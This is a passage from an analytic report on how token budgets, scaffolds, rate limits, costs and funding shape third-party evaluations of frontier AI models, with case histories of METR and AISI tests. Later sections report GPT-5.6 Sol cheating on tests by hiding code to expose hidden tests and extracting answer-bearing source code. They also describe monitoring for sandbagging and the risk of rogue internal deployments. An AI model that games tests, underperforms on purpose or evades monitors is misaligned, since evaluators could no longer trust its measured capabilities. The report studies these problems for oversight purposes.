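AISI attributes these results to longer tasks needing more tokens. For 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. Token use in these runs rose with the time a skilled person needs for the task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon. AISI gives the example of The Last Ones, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours and which no model finished on a budget below 30 million tokens.

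In a footnote, AISI describes the relationship between human task time and agent token use as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. It adds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These figures are inconsistent with that exponent, because going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.7.

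The footnote doesn't say which variable the exponent applies to. If it applies to human time, tokens grow as time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If it applies to tokens, human time grows as tokens to that power, so tokens grow as time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4. The table shows the results for both versions, assuming a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens.

| Human time | AISI's illustration | Exponent on human time | Exponent on tokens |
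|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Thousands | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 hour | Millions | 90,000–300,000 | 300,000–1.7M |
| 8 hours | – | 0.4M–2.4M | 2.4M–34M |
| 40 hours | Billions | 1.2M–12M | 12M–340M |

The exponent most likely applies to human time, even though applying it to tokens brings the numbers closer to the illustration. The illustration therefore probably makes costs rise much too fast. AISI says that compute rises "in proportion to" human time, which means an exponent of about 1, and its chart plots tokens against human time, the usual layout when time is the variable being raised to a power. AISI's May post allows a more direct check. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens. That matches the third column and is at the very bottom of the fourth. The match depends on the assumed 5,000 tokens, and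 AISI has said that a fuller account is forthcoming.

Even so, the power law is a poor guide to how large a cap should be. It describes the fewest tokens with which any model succeeded, while an agent that has to succeed reliably needs room for wrong turns. It also comes from fairly self-contained tasks. For a 20-hour task, the third column's formula gives at most 6 million tokens, a fifth of what The Last Ones required. That range chains 32 steps across many machines, and such work may take more tokens per human hour. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

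The law also helps to show how much the budget affects a measured horizon. If tokens were the only limit on agents, and the tokens a task needs rise no faster than the time it takes a human, then 20 times the budget should lengthen the horizon at least 20-fold. AISI's estimate rose only 7-fold, so agents with plenty of tokens still fail long tasks for other reasons.

### Where extra tokens added little

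The best-known case of a larger token budget making little difference is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had 32 million tokens but improved only modestly beyond 5 million. METR calculated the time horizon at each smaller budget by counting runs that had not finished within it as failures. It concluded from the resulting curves that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from more tokens.

METR's 32 million tokens are not comparable to AISI's token counts, however, because METR's scaffold sent the transcript several times per step. If it sent four copies each time, 32 million tokens covered about as many steps as 8 million would in a simple loop, and the gains faded at the equivalent of about 1.25 million. METR warns against comparing token counts across scaffolds. Its result therefore doesn't rule out late gains like those AISI saw between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

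Scores on other software tests also level off as the token budget grows. *SWE-Shift* (2026) gave agents a programming task in which something changes while they are working, for example because a collaborator edits the same files. Each doubling of the budget up to 4 million tokens added 0.8 to 2.7 points. Quadrupling it from there to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, and success rates were still between 7% and 12%. The agents failed because they relied on outdated information or deleted a collaborator's valid work, and they could make these mistakes at any budget.

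*BeyondSWE* (2026) finds that coding agents' performance flattens or declines at high token use, and that many long runs repeat the same steps without progress. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so this is weaker evidence and doesn't show that a tighter cap would have improved performance.

The effect of a larger token budget also varies among cyber tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model, anonymized as Model E, hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but that a substantially larger budget brought only a negligible improvement. A weak agent will use up whatever budget it gets, so a high rate of cut-off runs does not prove that the cap is lowering its score, and evaluators have to raise the cap to find out.

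On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. A single answer still understates what a model can do there, since allowing several submissions raised scores by 14 points and ten separate attempts did better still. But those gains come from the first few answers, which are short, and continuing for millions more tokens adds almost nothing.

### Why the gains differ

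The subject of a test does not fully explain how much a larger token budget raises scores. AISI's and METR's results fit the idea that hacking benefits from long runs and software work does not. But Model E gained almost nothing on cyber tasks, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests academic knowledge, rose by almost 12 points. Gains can also differ between tests in the same field, as they do for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro.

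AISI prefers a different explanation, that more tokens help where an agent can check its own work. An agent can see whether a program runs or an exploit works, and try something else if it fails, but it gets no such signal from a medical answer. McFadyen and colleagues' two feedback conditions come close to testing this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, resubmitting added 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when they didn't. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where agents could run code, the feedback made no significant difference to success, presumably because the agents already had much of that information.

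Self-checking also accounts for the flat curves in SWE-Shift, where agents could remove a collaborator's work and still pass the original tests, so the check they had didn't catch the mistake. Self-checking doesn't explain every effect of budget, though, because agents on Humanity's Last Exam gained 8 points from a larger budget without any feedback.

The scaffold's effect is harder to assess. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold throughout and still got steep curves on some benchmarks and flat ones on others, so the scaffold alone can't explain a curve's shape. It may well explain part of the gap between the results from METR and AISI, which used different scaffolds. Liu and colleagues found that after the first few compactions, agents scaled no faster than repeated fresh starts, which suggests that summaries lose what the agent has learned. The best human contestants on the same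 programming problems kept improving for days and overtook the agents. A scaffold with a better memory might keep the curve rising longer, so an evaluator who sees a plateau should try one before attributing the plateau to the model.

Model generation matters in nearly all of AISI's comparisons, and AISI dates the change to about November 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the closely related GPT-5.1 Codex came out. GPT-5.1 Codex was among the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. If this result and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are both right, the difference comes from the tasks or the scaffold, since the models are nearly the same. A larger budget also doesn't always help the best models most. In *Beyond Success Rate*, most models had solved nearly everything they were going to solve on Cybench within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash,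 a small, cheap model whose individual steps were weaker, kept finding solutions past 800. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off probably because it was too weak to get further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

Extra tokens raise a score when the test suite contains tasks that the model can solve but ran out of tokens before finishing, and the agent can notice its errors as it works. Both conditions can change with each new model, so evaluators can't assume that a token cap that was sufficient for one model will be sufficient for the next.

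### How the caps grew

In early 2025, METR capped each run at 2 million tokens. Replying to a question about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, Sato wrote that METR had originally chosen the figure as "high enough to not be a bottleneck", because the performance of agents at the time levelled off early. He did not expect a larger budget to help much, but thought the choice was possibly outdated and said that a colleague was re-examining it. By November 2025 the cap for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 32 million, although much of the 16-fold increase covered the scaffold's extra tokens per step. METR now checks after every evaluation whether the budget was sufficient, instead of relying on an assumption about earlier models.

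Other evaluators also raised their token budgets. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI raised its budget from 100,000 tokens in early 2025 to 1 million later that year, and McFadyen and colleagues used 10 million in 2026. AISI raised its budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million on its capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges.

AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its published trend. A constant budget makes models from different years comparable, and a low budget leaves enough failures to fit a curve. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. The resulting estimates are useful for measuring the pace of progress, but a developer could not use them to argue that a model is incapable of a 12-hour attack.

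Readers often can't tell what kind of cap applied to a result. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on their five main benchmarks, including developers' announcements, leaderboards and the benchmarks' own papers. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit and 57 did not state a limit on the number of turns.

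## Running time, rate limits and the cost of a full evaluation

Agents take longer to use up a larger token budget, so raising the cap affects how an evaluator schedules a test. The evaluator has to consider how long one attempt runs, how long the whole batch takes to finish, and how long staff need to set up the test and check the results.

### How long one run takes

If compaction keeps each call to the model at about 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million tokens covers about 1,000 calls. At 30 seconds per step, counting both the model's reply and the command that follows, those calls take a little over eight hours. These inputs are illustrative, and real steps can be much slower. McFadyen and colleagues let models reason for up to 16,000 tokens per call, and using that full allowance would take 200 seconds at an assumed 80 tokens a second.

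| Seconds per step | Time to use 100M tokens | Tokens used within an 8-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 100M (the whole budget) |
| 30 | 8.3 hours | 96M |
| 60 | 16.7 hours | 48M |
| 200 | 55.6 hours | 14M |

If each step takes 200 seconds and uses about 100,000 tokens, an agent can use only about 14 million tokens in eight hours, even if its limit is 100 million. When the developer's servers are busy, the agent may complete half as many steps in the same time. METR sets both a token limit and a time limit on its runs. It doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and with the scaffold.

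Measured speeds can be well below those in the illustration. McFadyen and colleagues used their own transcripts to convert Terminal-Bench's time limits into tokens, so that they could compare their budgets with earlier ones. A limit of 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens, or 2.2 million an hour. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take about 45 hours. A longer run would probably use tokens somewhat faster, because the agent would be re-reading a longer transcript.

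The longest evaluations now run for days. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that a model worked for 19 days without human help on one of its largest tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same task.

For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original study had no time limit and gave most attempts 1 billion tokens. At 100,000 tokens and 30 seconds per call, an agent can make about 20,000 calls in seven days and use 2 billion tokens, so it would run out of time after using a fifth of its token budget. Under this limit, the 19-day run would have ended little more than a third of the way through. Seven days is sensible for a leaderboard that has to keep up with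 new models, but running out of time is weak evidence that a model couldn't have finished.

### How long the whole batch takes

Evaluators save time by running many attempts at once. The developer's rate limit, which caps the number of tokens each customer can use per minute, restricts how many can run at the same time.

If each of the roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation used the 32 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Finishing in one day would require about 370,000 tokens a second. At an assumed rate limit of 10 million tokens a minute, the runs would take about 53 hours.

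| Test | Runs | Cap per run | Total at the cap | Time at 10M tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon suite | 1,000 | 32M | 32 billion | 53 hours |
| AISI's capture-the-flag suite | 355 | 50M | 17.75 billion | 30 hours |
| MirrorCode leaderboard | 90 | 10 billion | 900 billion | 62 days |

Actual totals are lower, because many agents succeed or give up before reaching the cap. The 10 million limit is also an assumption, and a developer can set a higher one for an evaluator. Beyond a certain point, a higher limit no longer helps, because the batch can't finish before its longest run. MirrorCode's leaderboard runs could still take seven days with unlimited throughput, and a rerun started on day six could take another seven.

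### How rate limits and errors lower scores

When requests exceed the rate limit, the server rejects some of them, and the scaffold waits and tries again. Waiting only makes the run longer, unless the run has a time limit that keeps counting, in which case the agent has less time to work.

If an evaluator starts all 1,000 runs at once under a limit of 10 million tokens a minute, each agent gets 10,000 tokens a minute on average, enough for one 100,000-token call every ten minutes. With an eight-hour time limit, it can make only 48 calls, using less than 5 million of its 32 million tokens. The model would look much weaker than it is, and the transcripts would show runs that stopped early. The evaluator could avoid this by running 50 agents at a time, since each needs 200,000 tokens a minute at full speed. Pausing each run's clock while the scaffold waits for the server would also work.

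Server errors mainly affect long runs. If each call has a 0.1% chance of an error that ends the run, 96% of 40-call runs will finish, but only 37% of 1,000-call runs. Counting the crashed runs as failures lowers the success rate on long tasks, and discarding them leaves little data on those tasks. Rerunning them until they finish is fairer, but unless the scaffold can save its state and resume, the evaluator would have to start an average of 2.7 runs for each 1,000-call run that finishes.

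McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each call to the model and reran every attempt that hit this timeout. They warn that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can make a capability curve appear to level off. If agents are slow enough to run out of time at 20 million tokens, the curve will be flat from there on, regardless of what the model could have done with more tokens.

Evaluators may have difficulty telling real rate limits from server faults when they test an unreleased model. METR (2026) reported in a security update that attackers stole one of its access keys and used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because it was used to odd rate-limit and server errors during large tests of pre-release models. Many of those errors don't reflect heavy use.

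Developers also have to work to keep an unreleased model available. Under the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a commenter who had apparently worked with both Anthropic and METR explained why the two organisations' early collaboration needed so much engineering support. METR wanted the model to be available and fast, while Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment system and had to maintain access control throughout. Both organisations were also growing quickly and kept changing their contact people.

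### Where the evaluator's time goes

In theory, METR needs about one day to complete all its runs. In practice the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

METR staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, this includes restricting who can use it and debugging any new behaviour in the developer's interface. They then do elicitation and start the main batch of runs, which they often have to restart because METR's infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Once the runs finish, they look for signs of cheating using language models, keyword searches and manual review. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle the final scores.

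A higher rate limit would shorten only part of the evaluation. Reading 100 of the 1,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take one person 33 hours, most of a working week. Skipping this check could change the result far more than a larger budget would. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as successes instead of failures would have raised METR's estimate of the model's time horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270.

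METR says it is working to speed up the process. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the release of Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit also uses. Sharing Hawk saves other evaluators from building their own software, but they still need staff to read transcripts. METR gives limited capacity as one reason its published time horizons have gaps. The recent models it lists without a time horizon include Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

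### What the runs cost

AISI reports that its tests at 50 million tokens cost about $10 per run on average, with a maximum below $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones. A few of the hardest approached $100.

These prices are low partly because most of an agent's tokens are text the model has already processed, which developers discount. According to the cloud consultancy DoiT, Anthropic and OpenAI charge a tenth of the normal input price for text that their servers have stored from an earlier call. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 50-million-token run would cost about $40 if 95% of its tokens were discounted and one in 300 was output. Without the discount, it would cost about $250. The average of $10 probably also reflects runs that ended well before the cap.

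AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks, so running each one five times takes 355 runs. At $10 per run, testing one model would cost $3,550. The total would be $21,300 at $60 per run and $35,500 at $100, although no realistic suite would consist entirely of runs that expensive. A few specialists working for one or two weeks would probably cost more than $3,550, so staff are likely to be the main expense for tests of this size.

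Repeated runs make it more expensive to show that an agent can't do a task. To have less than a 1% chance of seeing no successes from an agent that passes a task 30% of the time, an evaluator needs to run the task 13 times, or 923 runs for 71 tasks. Those runs would cost about $9,000 at AISI's average cost per run and up to $55,000 at its maximum.

Tests that last days cost much more. Epoch AI paid $2,600 for the 19-day run and $251 for the 14-hour gotree run, whereas many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task. The leaderboard version of MirrorCode runs each of its 30 tasks three times. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if all 90 runs cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if they all cost as much as the 19-day run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model solved 56% of the tasks, so a higher score may require longer runs.

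### Cost per success

Irregular suggests judging the economics of an attack by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low token cap, almost every run fails, so the evaluator pays for many failures per success. Raising the cap lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually most of the runs that can succeed have done so. The remaining agents have made a fatal mistake or met a problem they can't solve, and a higher cap only lets them spend more before failing.

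In the invented example below, an agent attempts one hard task 100 times at $0.80 per million tokens, roughly the discounted rate worked out above. Two runs succeed after 4 million tokens, 18 after 8 million, 20 after 16 million, 10 after 40 million and two after 90 million. The others continue until they reach the cap.

| Token cap | Successes out of 100 | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each extra success |
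|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 2 | $398 | $199 | – |
| 10M | 20 | $762 | $38 | $20 |
| 20M | 40 | $1,338 | $33 | $29 |
| 50M | 50 | $2,698 | $54 | $136 |
| 100M | 52 | $4,682 | $90 | $992 |

AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in their own data on difficult challenges. They suggest that evaluators look for the lowest point of the curve to estimate capability without overspending.

The lowest point shows what an attack would cost someone who sets the cap efficiently, but stopping there can underestimate the most a model can do. In the example, the 20-million cap would give a success rate of 40% instead of 52%. The last two successes cost almost $1,000 each, which might still be cheap for an attacker who expects to steal far more. Evaluators can report both the lowest cost and the highest success rate from one set of runs at the highest cap.

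### Who pays for the tokens

METR pays for little of this computing itself. It says it is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It also accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Free tokens could weaken an evaluator's independence. The developer decides how many to provide, and a small allowance can lower the score even if no one tampers with the test. An evaluator that relies on the tokens for its other research also has more to lose from offending the developer. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. Several developers were also providing free access for research unrelated to any particular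 evaluation.

Manufacturers normally supply the product for a safety test, and evaluators who had to pay for tokens might run smaller tests. Free tokens are a less direct conflict of interest than cash because they can't pay salaries. They also remove a reason to economise on token budgets. The theft showed the drawback of this, since METR was not paying for the tokens and so had no spending ceiling that might have alerted it.

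In the same post, METR's founder said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together gave less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened its rules and now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has also committed to disclosing in its reports any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

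Confidentiality agreements probably limit METR's independence more than free tokens do. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. These restrictions would have applied even if METR had paid for the tokens. Both sides understood informally that the review was meant only to protect confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. The published report included an unflattering finding, the model's high rate of cheating, but METR still cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

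Public funding is one alternative. AISI is part of the British government and also supports METR. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Public money reduces an evaluator's dependence on developers, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country has interests of its own.

Alternatively, developers can pay evaluators. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. Before accepting work, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Fees can cover staff as well as computing, while free tokens cover only computing. But a client that dislikes the results can hire someone else next time, a pressure METR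 avoids by refusing payment.

Evaluators can also pay for computing with grants. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI a $600,000 grant for its compute budget. That would pay for about 26 MirrorCode evaluations if every run cost as much as the gotree run, but only two if every run cost $2,600. METR, which supported MirrorCode's development with a grant, could probably afford to buy its own tokens for ordinary time-horizon tests. At $0.80 per million tokens, 1,000 runs that each used 32 million would cost about $26,000, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026.

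However, grant funding cannot buy access to a model that its developer does not sell. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the models' developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

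## How limits shaped published pre-release tests

An evaluator who has a model for only a few days gets little benefit from good software and free tokens. Since 2024, outside evaluators have published tests of unreleased models, usually with a caveat about what limited their work. Sometimes the main limit came from the developer, which allowed little time or supplied an unfinished version of the model. In other cases, the evaluator had done little work on the scaffold, or the tasks could not be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

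### o1-preview and a score that was still rising

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public model trained to reason at length before answering. METR had access for about a week and tested it and the smaller o1-mini on autonomy and AI research tasks. At first, o1-preview did much worse than GPT-4o, OpenAI's older general-purpose model. After METR spent four days adapting the scaffold, o1-preview matched the best public model METR had tested.

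METR reported that the new models did not exceed the best public model, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. This was because the models' reasoning and planning looked strong to the people reading the transcripts, a small amount of scaffold work had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Without the four days of scaffold work, METR would have reported that OpenAI's new reasoning model was a step backwards. The model probably did poorly at first because METR had developed its earlier scaffolds on models that did not reason at length before each reply. Many fixable failures remained when METR's access ended, so it had probably not reached the point at which its own guidelines let an evaluator stop tuning.

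People who discussed the report at the time considered the possibility that 70% of the observed failures were essentially spurious. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, and the setup caused 70% of its 60 failures. If evaluators fixed the setup and repeated those 42 runs, the score could be anywhere from 40% to 82%, depending on how many succeeded. That range is too wide to tell an evaluator much about the model's limits.

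OpenAI's one-week limit mattered most here, because the score was still rising when the week ended. METR could not have prepared a suitable scaffold in advance, since it had never worked with this kind of model.

### o1 and the problem of the earlier checkpoint

Three months later, METR tested an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during development) of the full o1 model, which OpenAI had supplied. METR had about ten days and could not see the model's reasoning. It did not test the o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024 or the more expensive o1-pro. At least one reader assumed that the results described the released model, and METR staff corrected him.

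An evaluator who has only an earlier checkpoint can't tell whether the final model will be stronger or weaker. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, which may improve its use of tools, but late safety training may make it refuse some tasks. Results from the earlier checkpoint are still evidence about the final model, but the evaluator has to allow for a difference of unknown size.

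Without the reasoning, METR also had less evidence for sorting failures. If an agent submits a wrong answer after three steps, its reasoning may show that it misread the task, thought it was out of time, or meant to fail. METR would treat those three failures differently, but they look the same in a record of commands and outputs.

METR tested o1 in a baseline agent and an improved one, which gives readers a rough idea of how much the score depends on the scaffold. If the improved agent does much better, a third version might do better still, so the evaluator should be slow to treat its best score as the most the model can do. METR published its fuller account on 31 January 2025, about eight weeks after the release and too late to affect OpenAI's decision to release the model.

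The government institutes CAISI and AISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute, tested o1 together. They described their findings as a preliminary, partial assessment at one point in time, using methods that were still changing quickly (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered only a few domains, and the institutes said that judging the size and likelihood of a risk would require looking at factors outside the evaluation. They offered no view on whether o1 was fit for release.

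More time would have helped METR settle how capable o1-preview was. But the institutes' last caveat was that even a complete measurement of o1's abilities would not settle how risky it was, because risk also depends on who uses a model, what safeguards it has and what defences the targets have. The limits the institutes named came from their own methods and scope.

### o3, o4-mini and the dispute over testing time

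In April 2025, METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. It also said that testing a model's capabilities before release is not enough on its own to manage the risks.

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of o3 at about 1.8 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from two months earlier, and that of o4-mini at about 1.5 times. METR had updated its suite with newer tasks and bug fixes, and Sato explained that METR had rerun Claude on the new version so that the chart compared all the models on the same tasks.

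METR apparently gave OpenAI's models 16 million tokens per run and Claude 2 million. Part of o3's lead came from the larger budget unless Claude had stopped improving before 2 million tokens, as METR believed models of that period did. AISI later said that bigger budgets rarely changed results before late 2025, which supports METR's choice but doesn't settle whether Claude had stopped improving.

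OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it was compromising on safety. TechCrunch reported that reply alongside a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week for an upcoming launch. The reply doesn't really answer METR's complaint. A company can test its own model thoroughly and still give outside testers too little time to find out what the model can do, and the public relies on the outside results when it doesn't want to take the company's word.

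The developer does not always set the time limit, however. Two months later, METR tested several downloadable models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involved and no deadline, yet it spent only about one workday on elicitation for each model, less than on some earlier ones. It used a single scaffold, Triframe, with a budget of 8 million tokens per run for two DeepSeek models and 2 million for the rest. METR thought a different scaffold might do much better.

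METR also expected that a larger budget would do little for any model except Qwen2.5-72B, and it had trouble running a larger budget for that model because the hosting service was unreliable. The main limits here were METR's own priorities and a third company's servers. Unlimited access time therefore doesn't guarantee a thorough test, because evaluators have few staff and assign them to the models they consider most dangerous.

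### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR more access, including to the model's reasoning, which METR hadn't been able to review with o1. METR examined whether the model might contribute to a catastrophe by automating AI research, surviving on its own outside anyone's control, or sabotaging the work of the company using it. METR had an AI system read the model's reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

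METR sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before publishing. According to Sato, the public version left out some context about the interim report and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. In the o1 tests the evaluator lacked information, but this time METR had information it could not publish.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation three months later is the best documented of METR's tests, because METR published its dates.

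| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR receives the same checkpoint with visible reasoning and sends OpenAI its assurance checklist |
| 7 | METR receives a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions on the checklist |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI tells METR that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
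| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report to review |
| 19 | METR publishes |

METR had the model for ten days before it had to show OpenAI a draft, but it learned which version was final only after a week, and of the possible bug a day later. It collected the results in its report after that, except those it says come from an early checkpoint. If the draft already contained the main figures, METR produced them in about two days.

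A developer that wanted to could supply enough computing power to finish, within 48 hours, the 385 runs that METR checked for cheating. Even if every run used its full cap of 32 million tokens, the total would be 12.3 billion tokens, or about 4.3 million a minute. Reading transcripts is slower, and METR saved time by relying partly on work it had already done. The failed runs that its staff read to look for faulty tasks came from an early checkpoint, as did 11 of the 31 AI research transcripts in which METR searched the model's reasoning for deliberate underperformance.

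The first of these shortcuts is fairly safe, since a broken task is broken for every checkpoint. The second is less safe, because a model's willingness to underperform could change between checkpoints. The search could also miss cases. In an earlier trial, the automated monitor caught 79% of reasoning that researchers had written to imitate deliberate underperformance. In the search itself, it flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms.

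METR also gave the model two programming projects that it estimated would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text-based adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, three of them by an early checkpoint, but five failures are only weak evidence that it could never succeed.

METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement and that six more months of development on the same trend would also pose little risk. Because a company can use a model internally before releasing it, METR assumed that OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model for 60 days, and started the six-month forecast that much earlier. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information about this, which made METR more confident that its upper bound was justified.

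OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, judging that the model did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its system of risk levels. The results with Codex, the results with the simple scaffold with compaction, and the token curve gave METR no reason to raise its estimate. The main limit in this case was OpenAI's timetable, which reduced the number of checks METR could run on the final model.

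Irregular tested the same model's hacking skills for OpenAI and reported that the model could not solve hard challenges. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and could not carry out a whole attack alone on a reasonably well-defended target. When Irregular tested GPT-5, its suite had only six hard challenges. If the suite was still that size, and the model had the same chance at each challenge, failing all six would be compatible with a success rate as high as 39%.

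### Access to models inside the companies

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out the danger of sabotage by AI agents inside the company that built them. METR thought a convincing assessment of this danger might require much closer work with the developer. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a first attempt at such an assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

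The four companies let METR test internal models, read their reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. According to METR's progress report, these were each company's most capable models. Outside evaluators usually see a model in the weeks before its launch and have to finish before the launch date. This assessment instead covered a fixed month, and the companies were already using the models internally, whether or not they planned to sell them.

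METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. More tokens or better scaffolds could only have strengthened the finding about ability.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR said the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The remaining weakness is that taking part was voluntary. If companies in such a scheme can withdraw unannounced before publication, readers can't tell whether the participants are typical or just have the least to hide.

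At about the same time, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and had the opposite problem from METR's in 2024. AISI had enough tokens but too few hard tasks, since the model solved all of its longest capture-the-flag tasks and completed most of The Last Ones. The length of the task set, not the configuration, limited what AISI could conclude about the model's time horizon.

In June 2026 METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often that METR could not settle on a time horizon. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. This happened even though OpenAI had provided more access and information than for any earlier test METR had described. METR received the final checkpoint, a version without filters, access to the raw reasoning, a guide to setting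 up Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's internal practices.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared. METR's own test suite could not support that conclusion by itself. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, testing a model before release can't rule that out, and evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so.

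### The newest models

METR tested both Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

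METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and finds no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. That is strictly compatible with METR's disclaimer, but a reader could easily take it to mean that METR had checked the threshold.

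Anthropic made a similar claim about METR's results in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which explains that Mythos and the publicly available Fable are the same model with different safeguards. Testing Mythos therefore shows what Fable could do without its stricter filters on biology and hacking. METR's list of its own evaluation reports, which runs to September 2026, includes Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a METR report that Anthropic included in the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2. When an evaluator's findings reach the public mainly through the developer's document, the developer has more control over how they are presented.

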